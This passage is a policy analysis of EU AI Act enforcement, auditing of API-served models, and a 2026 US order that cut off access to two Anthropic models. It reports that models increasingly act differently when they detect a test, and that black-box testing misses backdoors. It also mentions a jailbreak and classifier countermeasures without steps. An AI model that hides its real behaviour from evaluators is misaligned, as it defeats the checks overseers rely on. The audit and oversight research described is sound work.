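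The Commission's argument is stronger for the duties on systemic-risk models. It told Soares that these duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could do. Under the Commission's guidelines, later versions that a provider develops from the same pre-training run also count as the same model.

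If a company was testing a new version of a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that the company already had a duty to assess the model's risks, including those that arise in its own tests. Similarly, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is much weaker for a model from a new pre-training run that nobody in Europe could use yet.

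Scannell's reading fits the wording of Article 2 better, while the Commission's fits the purpose of the systemic-risk rules. The Court of Justice of the EU would make the final decision. It can use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it, and the Commission's guidelines don't bind the Court. The companies may also raise timing, because the May and July incidents took place before the Commission could fine anyone. However, the duties already applied to newly released models.

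Even if the exemption applies, it protects the developers only from the AI Act. National laws against hacking and the EU's rules on liability for defective products still apply. Gori notes that under the liability rules, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control without the manufacturer's consent. He questions whether this should be enough, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent it.

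### Models that stay inside the laboratory

A developer may also use a model for its own work and never release it. It could spend a year using its best model to write software and run experiments while Europeans had access only to an older one.

Under Recital 97, the duties for models don't apply to purely internal use if that use isn't essential for providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. An American developer that uses an unreleased model to check its own accounts would probably meet both conditions. A developer that uses one to write the code for a chatbot on sale in Germany might not meet the first. The Commission would still have to explain how a model that nobody in the EU can use was placed on the EU market.

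If the developer later releases the model in the EU, the AI Office can review its earlier training and testing, because the documentation has to cover both. It gets no such opportunity if the model stays in the laboratory. The Commission also can't use its strongest sanction, withdrawing a model from the market, because the model was never on the EU market.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient and the AI Office mainly needs political backing, money and expertise. However, one of the powers he listed for Soares is to restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market", and more staff would not extend that power to unreleased models.

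Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, is more interested in preventing the next incident, since a provider can reply that it has shut down the model involved and now uses another. Pandit suggests that regulators hold companies to their promises under the Code of Practice and spell out what regulators could require, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until the provider has solved the safety problem. This would help with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the code, but a developer that hasn't signed has made no such promises.

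### Fining a company that has nothing in Europe

A regulator can have jurisdiction over a company's conduct and still be unable to make the company pay a fine. The best-known example is Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet without asking permission and sells police forces a tool that searches them for a match. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Data protection authorities in several member states decided that this included Clearview, and four of them fined it.

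| Authority | Year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2023 | €5.2 million for not complying with the first decision |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if the violations continued |

Excluding the conditional Dutch penalty, these fines add up to €95.7 million. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb wrote that the authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans against Clearview. The company had told the Dutch authority that it had no place of business or customers in the EU, that the GDPR did not apply to it and that the decision was unenforceable.

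Clearview has so far been right about enforcement, but its position on jurisdiction is doubtful. In the United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, a tribunal accepted that the company's work for foreign police forces was outside the law's scope, but a higher tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025.

A state's power to seize property ends at its borders. French officials can seize money from a bank account in Paris, but they would need an American court's help to reach one in New York, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. Fines from the European Commission have the same weakness, because the EU treaties rely on member states' national procedures to enforce them, and those procedures are useful only if the company has assets in a member state.

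Authorities have therefore looked for people and organisations within their reach. In 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the Swedish police for using Clearview. The Dutch authority warned that organisations in the Netherlands could expect heavy fines for using it, and began to examine whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. In Austria, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, which could cause problems for a manager who travels to Europe. Measures like these can keep a product out of the EU, but they do little for Europeans whose photographs are already in an American database.

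The frontier developers have far more to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin and many paying customers across the EU. If one of them refused to pay a fine, the authorities could try to seize its European bank balances or payments due from European customers. The Commission could also restrict the company's models if it was willing to risk American retaliation. The summer incidents are the reverse of the Clearview case, because the companies' money is within reach but the Act may not apply to what they did.

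A small foreign developer that sells API access online and has no office in Europe is in a position closer to Clearview's. It does have European customers to lose, which gives the Commission some leverage as long as the income from them exceeds the cost of complying. The Act also requires it to appoint an authorised representative, but the penalty for not appointing one is another fine that the Commission would struggle to collect.

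## What can be checked when a model is available only through an API?

A company that rents a model through an API can measure how well the model does a particular task. It can often detect that the model has changed, but it usually can't find out what changed. The model's replies also don't show how the developer trained it or what went wrong in the developer's own tests. The AI Act makes developers disclose some of this, but the AI Office can demand much more than a company that builds on the model can.

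### What inputs and outputs show

Suppose the start-up behind the Lyon tool takes 500 anonymised patient records and has doctors list what a good summary of each must mention. It sends the records through the API and counts the summaries that include everything on the doctors' list for that record. Researchers call this kind of access black-box access, because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

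Such a test covers the service that customers use, including its filters, on the task they use it for. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The method also works for any model design.

However, the results cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Even if all 500 summaries were complete, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, and a rare combination of drugs that appears in none of the records would remain untested. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also reports that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

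A reply can have several explanations. When a model declines to describe how to make a toxin, it may lack the information, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

Deeper access can settle some of these questions. The table adapts Charnock and colleagues' classification. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while producing an answer.

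| Access | What the tester can do | Questions it can help answer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Send inputs and read outputs | Does the service do this task well today? Do its answers differ from last month's? | Why they differ; how the model handles inputs nobody tried |
| Special API | Switch off filters, read the model's reasoning, query a version without training to refuse | Did the model refuse because it couldn't answer or because a safeguard stopped it? | Abilities that no prompt brings out |
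| Grey-box | See the probabilities behind each word and some activations; fine-tune the model | How close was the model to a different answer? Does a little retraining bring out a dangerous ability? | Behaviour that shows only deeper inside the model |
| White-box | Read and alter all activations; control fine-tuning fully | Does the model have hidden abilities or behaviour that prompts miss? | How the developer trained it and what the developer already knows |
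| Records and staff | Read training records, internal test results and logs; interview employees | Were the test questions in the training data? Did the developer leave out bad results? What happened in an incident? | Whether the records are complete |

Fine-tuning is a useful check because a model trained to refuse a request may still be able to fulfil it. If a little retraining makes the model comply, someone who stole the weights could retrain it the same way.

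Records may matter more to a regulator than the model itself. A regulator would not have discovered the break-ins of summer 2026 through API requests, however many it sent. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues more generally that rigorous audits need both access to the model's internals and information about how the developer built and tested it.

The access needed depends on the question. A hospital that wants to check whether a model's summaries are complete can learn most of what it needs from inputs and outputs, but an authority that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon probably can't.

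### How one name can cover different models

A customer picks a model by name, but the company that hosts it decides what runs under that name. The developer may retrain the model slightly to block a newly discovered way around its safeguards. The host may compress the model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory and can make the answers a little worse. Someone may edit the filters or the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. The host may also send some requests to a different model.

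Some changes to a model's behaviour are accidental. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with an altered system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees twice and a bad update once. In the same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. Nobody detected the faults for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A hospital that requests a few dozen summaries a day would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

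Answers also vary when the model and the prompt stay the same. The software usually picks each word partly at random, and the other requests that a chip processes at the same time can slightly alter the calculation. One odd summary therefore proves very little, and a tester has to compare many.

### What tests of commercial APIs have found

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024) checked four of Meta's open-weight Llama models across 31 endpoints (each one model served by one host) in the summer of 2024. They sent the same prompts to each endpoint and to a copy of Meta's published weights, then tested whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. But a failure doesn't prove that a host cheated, since an honest host may compress a model or choose unusual settings.

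*API-TAIL* (2026), a study by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish honest differences, such as an unusual setting, from the substitution of another model. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how unlikely each of the endpoint's answers would be if that model had written it. An unusual setting tends to shift all the answers together, so the method first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still look unusually unlikely, which may have come from another model.

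The researchers collected 143,955 responses and used 26 ordinary endpoints for two open-weight models to measure false alarms. No honest endpoint failed more than 6.9% of the simulated audits. They then simulated a dishonest host by replacing a tenth of the answers with another model's. With 200 requests, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. Adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', detected no swaps in the main comparison when adjusted to accept the same range of honest settings.

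Even the new method can miss a substitute that is closely related to the advertised model. In one case, when the previous release of the same model supplied a quarter of the answers, the test caught only 7% of swaps. The study used simulated swaps, so it doesn't estimate how often hosts cheat. The tester also needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use the method to check closed models such as Claude.

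An outsider can still compare a closed model's current outputs with its earlier ones. Before a model produces a word or part of a word, it calculates a probability for each candidate, and some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely candidates. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked these probabilities by sending the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at 10 companies for more than four months. A lasting shift in the probabilities suggests that something behind the endpoint has changed.

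The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year. Open-weight models accounted for 34, though hosts of such models ran most of the endpoints. The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no direct confirmation of what had happened, because when they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

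Hourly checks of this kind would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return the probabilities. A host can also make the checks more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require longer replies from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, works without the probabilities. It looks for short inputs for which two first words are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can then change which one it outputs. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another with about twice as many weights.

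Hourly monitoring with this method would cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year, but most of the endpoints in the study were cheap. The tester also has to see the first word that the model produces. Testers could not see it on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because these hid the model's reasoning, and this could also be a problem for frontier models that reason before they answer.

The worst results come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including to people in countries that the developers don't serve. Of the 24 endpoints it tested at three popular services, 11 failed a check that compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. On a benchmark of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through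 the resellers.

A failed check suggests that the model was swapped but doesn't prove it. The other 14 services may be better or worse. A European hospital can buy from Google directly and has little reason to use a reseller, but it may not know where a subcontractor buys access.

Unannounced changes are evidently common among companies that host open-weight models. None of these studies shows that a frontier developer secretly swaps its closed models, but outsiders have the fewest ways to check closed models.

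### How many prompts does a test need?

A detector that notices a change can't show whether the change does any harm. To find out, the start-up has to run its 500 records again and have someone mark the summaries. Say 92% were complete in March and 88% in June. The usual test divides the difference by the amount of random variation to expect if nothing had changed, using the average of the two rates, 90%:

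z = (0.92 − 0.88) / √(0.90 × 0.10 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.04 / 0.019 ≈ 2.1

By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as evidence of a real difference, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time. The start-up has just enough evidence to complain to its supplier. But if it ran the test every week, it should expect two or three false alarms a year even if the model never changed.

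Smaller declines are much harder to detect. Suppose the true rate falls from 90% to 89% and the start-up wants an 80% chance of noticing, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of prompts it needs in each round is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.11) / 0.01² ≈ 14,700

or roughly 15,000. With 500 prompts, its chance of noticing would be about 8%. Yet at a hospital group that produces 200,000 summaries a year, a one-point fall means 2,000 more incomplete summaries.

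Both formulas treat the two rounds as separate samples. The start-up uses the same records each time, so it can look only at those whose result changed. If 5% of the results differ between rounds, about 4,000 prompts are enough to detect the same one-point fall. The advantage shrinks if the model's answers vary a lot from one run to the next.

Marking the summaries is the expensive part. If a doctor needs five minutes per summary, a round of 500 takes about 42 hours and a round of 15,000 takes 1,250 hours, or nearly eight months of full-time work. Another AI model could do much of the marking, but someone would have to check its work for mistakes too.

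A small deployer can therefore expect to catch a large decline in model performance but miss a small one. It makes sense to run a cheap change detector often and save the marked test for when the detector raises an alarm or the supplier announces a new version. A national authority could spread the cost by maintaining one large set of test records for many hospitals. It would have to keep the records secret, because a developer that trained on them could raise its model's score without necessarily improving the model. The shared test could still miss a problem that affects only one hospital's instructions or one host's copy of the model.

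### What developers have to tell companies that build on their models

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the documentation that model providers must give downstream providers under the AI Act, such as the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, number of parameters and licence. Model providers must also explain how to integrate the model and, where applicable, describe the type and origin of its training data. The list doesn't include error rates, notice of changes or the test results that the AI Office can request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*.

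A downstream provider can argue for more than the minimum documentation. Article 53, as reproduced by Better Regulation, requires the documentation to give the provider "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The provider could argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without knowing how often the model fails. The developer could reply that its test results are confidential, because the same provision protects trade secrets.

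The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) goes somewhat further for developers that have signed it. They promise to give downstream providers the additional information they need, normally within 14 days of a request. They also promise to update the documentation for new versions of a model and to keep the old documentation for ten years. But the chapter sets no notice period for model changes, so a developer could change a model and update the documentation the same day.

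National authorities have to request information through the AI Office, and can do so only when they strictly need it for their own supervision. The code's *Model Documentation Form* shows who each item is for. Developers should offer downstream providers the items meant for them without waiting for a request, but they provide the items meant for authorities only when the AI Office asks.

These limits matter most for high-risk systems. A company in Tallinn, for example, might use an American model to sort job applications. Once the delayed rules apply, Article 15 will require the company's system to be suitably accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout its life. The company can test the whole system on sample applications, but it may still not know why the model ranks some candidates lower, whether the developer trained the model on similar samples, or whether next month's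 version will behave the same way.

Article 25(4) should help because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance that the provider needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) confirms that this covers model suppliers. But the two sides may disagree about what the provider needs. A developer with many thousands of customers has little reason to negotiate with a small company in Tallinn, and it could forbid high-risk uses if it found the duty too burdensome.

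### Why developers limit access, and what would help

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use the probabilities a model assigns to words to work out details of its size and design. An evaluator who learns how to get around a filter could leak the method, and detailed information about training data could help a competitor. Logs can contain other customers' conversations, and Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual requests directly affects users' privacy.

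These limits also protect a company that would rather not publish bad results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information.

Fixed versions are probably the simplest remedy for customers. If an API name always refers to the same version, the start-up can test that version once and test the next one before it switches. The developer has to keep hardware available for the old version, and the old version keeps any flaws that were fixed in the new one. Most customers also can't verify that the version behind the name is unchanged, so they have to rely on the developer's promise.

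A developer's promise to give notice of changes is more useful if the contract counts changes to compression, filters and system prompts as well as new weights. The contract could also require, say, 60 days' notice and a period in which both versions run, so that the customer can compare them. An urgent security fix can't wait 60 days, but the developer can tell customers about it the same day. These terms reduce the developer's flexibility and take up computing power, and the customer still has to pay for retesting. A large hospital group could perhaps negotiate them, while a ten-person start-up would probably have to accept the standard contract.

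Technical proof would reduce the need for trust. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests running models in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can certify what software is running. This may slow the service, and it works only if the host adopts it. A mathematical proof that a given model produced a given answer is also possible, but it takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, which is too slow for a doctor waiting for a summary. Neither kind of proof would show whether the model is any good.

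Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while they run and finds that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. Those 15 are ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs a model itself and wants to deceive an inspector.

Independent evaluators could examine a model on everyone's behalf to answer questions that customers can't. They can get fairly deep access through a special API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues also recommend safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of what each evaluator did, non-disclosure agreements and supervised reading rooms. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes on-site evaluation as preferable but unfeasible for now.

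All this takes up the developer's staff and can delay a release. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The AI Office also has the legal power to evaluate models itself, though its small staff limits how often it can.

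Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. The lowest matches the best current practice, and auditors at that level rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception at the highest level, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Any audit can also become misleading within days or weeks as the model and the software around it change. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, monitor the API automatically and withdraw a finding when those conditions no longer apply.

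## What happens when access to a foreign model is cut off?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched both off worldwide for almost three weeks. Most customers could go back to an older model, so the damage was limited. But no European authority had a say in the decision or any legal means of reversing it. EU law lets the Commission keep a model off the European market, but not order anyone to supply one.

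### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards against this use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

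Within days, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Senior officials then held a series of tense calls with the company, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June (11:21 p.m. in Lyon), Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Under the letter, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

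The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic had given about 200 organisations a preview of Mythos before June. A few of them, such as the American companies Cisco and Dragos, could still use this earlier version after the cutoff (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access.

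On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners". The list included over 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 remained unavailable at that point, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide through Anthropic's own services on 1 July and was due to return to cloud marketplaces later.

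Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. ENISA gained access only in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

This was a mild test for most Europeans because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short a time for a bank or hospital to build anything important on it. The British MP Al Carns said British hospitals had been piloting the model, but a pilot can't have gone very far in three days. If the order had covered a model that companies had relied on for a year, the start-up behind the Lyon tool would have had a few hours on a Friday night to replace it.

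### How using an online service became an export

Export controls let a state forbid or license the supply of goods, software or technology to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian technology that also has military uses. It usually publishes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

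Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a congressional committee in July that other government departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that the law did not require them to. Those departments do review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a Portuguese engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Portugal, even though the code never leaves California. The rule doesn't apply to foreigners with permanent residence.

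Lawyers disagree about whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

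Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers the risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is a strange basis for a ban that applies to Dutch hospitals as well as Russian spy agencies, and Mayer Brown's lawyers know of no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners.

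Rozenshtein calls the legal framework behind the government's position plausible, at least on its face. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer could be an export if it helped someone build a cyber weapon. That would justify controls on such answers, but to justify a ban on all use, the government would also have to show that the model's safeguards could not reliably stop them.

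A second argument is that access to a model starts to resemble a transfer of its technology if a rival can reproduce much of that technology through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that the rules on deemed exports already exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code.

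Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later without giving up the power it had claimed. In July, Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for new models.

### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where someone is and a bank card shows a billing address, but neither shows citizenship, so Anthropic could not easily tell a French student in Texas from an American one.

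Checking users' nationality is even harder with business customers, because one account may serve staff of a dozen nationalities or a product with thousands of users of its own. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such an order could cover any internal tool or automated agent that passes requests to the model. If a hospital in Houston had used the Lyon tool with Fable 5, someone would have had to check the immigration status of every doctor who used it.

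Blocking a whole territory is much easier. An order that cut off only users in the EU would leave most Americans unaffected, so it could last longer. The June order quickly met resistance at home because it deprived American companies of a product they wanted. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it. When the government began to relax the order, it cleared American organisations first.

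### The dispute over the security risk

Officials were worried about what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. It is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so a serious failure of those safeguards could give the public something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the failure that the Amazon researchers had found made a cyber weapon usable. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A senior official told Politico that the government turned to export controls only "after begging them for hours" to cooperate. Officials may also have had China in mind. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports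 concerns that China could obtain Mythos or copy its abilities through distillation. Kessler testified that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

Anthropic objected that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for a limited set of requests. It described the flaws Fable 5 had found as minor. Several less capable models found the same flaws when Anthropic later tested them. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

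The company also argued that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but under a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The security experts wrote in their open letter that defenders had lost a good tool, while attackers could still use other models with similar abilities.

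Anthropic has given much more detail than the officials about what this jailbreak revealed. It also reports that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extremely strong. But its tests can't rule out that somebody would soon have found a broader jailbreak. A British government team had reported "substantial progress" towards one on the day of the release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A government may reasonably want to act before a safeguard fails completely, especially if the company seems unwilling to respond.

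It is harder to explain why the order covered only one company. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March after the two sides disagreed about military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order, Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. The Defence Secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the order as proof that he had been right to break with the company. Customers in Europe could not tell how much the dispute mattered, so they could not predict when the models would return.

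### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8 answers these instead.

Anthropic made four broader commitments to the US government. When a new model substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards so they can test both before release. It will tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and it will help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry. Frenkel and Swanson report that Lutnick's own list includes detecting and addressing risks proactively and working with the government on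 standards for future models.

The settlement also affects people who had no part in it. A programmer in Porto now has more harmless requests blocked because of a safeguard that Anthropic developed with American officials. The AI Office can demand its own evaluation of a model on the EU market. If an order like the one in June were in force, Anthropic would presumably need an American licence to let the office's staff test the model, because they are foreign nationals under American law, and could face a European fine if it refused the office access.

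### Requests, country bans and delayed releases

A government can also restrict access without issuing an order. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the norm because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

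After further government testing, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began. A White House official denied that the government had approved the release, saying "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). An executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing, but OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion, because a competitor had just lost its best product overnight. An informal request also leaves foreign customers with even less to challenge than a letter does, since there is no legal decision to take to court.

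Developers exclude some countries on their own initiative. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China or Russia. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies that are majority-owned by firms from such countries, wherever they operate, so a Chinese group's German subsidiary can lose access while its German competitors keep it. Some customers get around such bans through the unofficial resellers described earlier. The bans still show that suppliers can, with some effort, sort customers by country and ownership, even if they can't sort them by nationality.

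In Europe, companies have more often delayed products than withdrawn them. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, examines 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, as did 7% in the UK. The report attributes 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets mainly to regulation, in particular data protection law. These attributions are tentative because they rest on public sources, and a company may blame regulation for a delay when its product isn't ready.

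The delays have rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. The main exception was Claude 3 Opus, the highest-ranked model at the time. Its web app reached the EU 71 days late, though businesses could use the model through the API from the start. Among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026, the researchers found none that a company had delayed or withheld from the EU. They suggest that American security concerns may now be a bigger obstacle than European regulation. They also found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but their data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on models.

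Companies may also withhold products built on models. In June 2026, Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU that year, though Europeans could use it on Macs. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, which it says would require it to give competing assistants deep access to users' devices as soon as it launched its own. Apple offered to introduce a safer form of access over 18 months, but says the Commission refused. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that a Commission spokesman replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" because nothing in the law stops Apple from introducing new products.

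Both accounts can be accurate. The law doesn't ban Siri AI, but it attaches a condition that Apple doesn't want to meet.

| Restriction | Who decided | Length | What the EU could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | The US government, by legal order | 19 days | Ask Washington to lift it |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the US government's request | 13 days | Ask Washington or OpenAI |
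| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Apple, citing EU law | No end date as of June 2026 | Accept Apple's terms or wait for Apple to accept the EU's |

### When is a threat to exclude a model credible?

The AI Act doesn't oblige anyone to offer a model, and other EU laws don't make up for this. Competition law can occasionally force a dominant company to supply something its rivals can't do without, but the conditions are strict, cases take years, and no European ruling releases an American company from an American order. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a trade law from 2023, allows the EU to retaliate against a country that uses economic pressure to influence European policy. It works mostly by restricting that country's trade and companies, which could hurt American suppliers but would not have restored access to Fable 5.

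The EU's influence over a developer therefore depends largely on the threat to shut it out. Suppose that a developer would lose a profit of V if the Commission excluded its model, that it puts the chance of exclusion at p, and that compliance would cost C. If it cares only about money, it complies when

p × V > C

If exclusion from the European market would cost the developer €1 billion and compliance would cost €50 million, the developer should comply when it sees more than a 5% chance of exclusion. Europe's market is large enough that even a doubtful threat is effective when the demand is modest. But if the Commission wants the developer to hold back its best model for months, at a cost of €600 million, the developer should comply only if it sees more than a 60% chance of exclusion.

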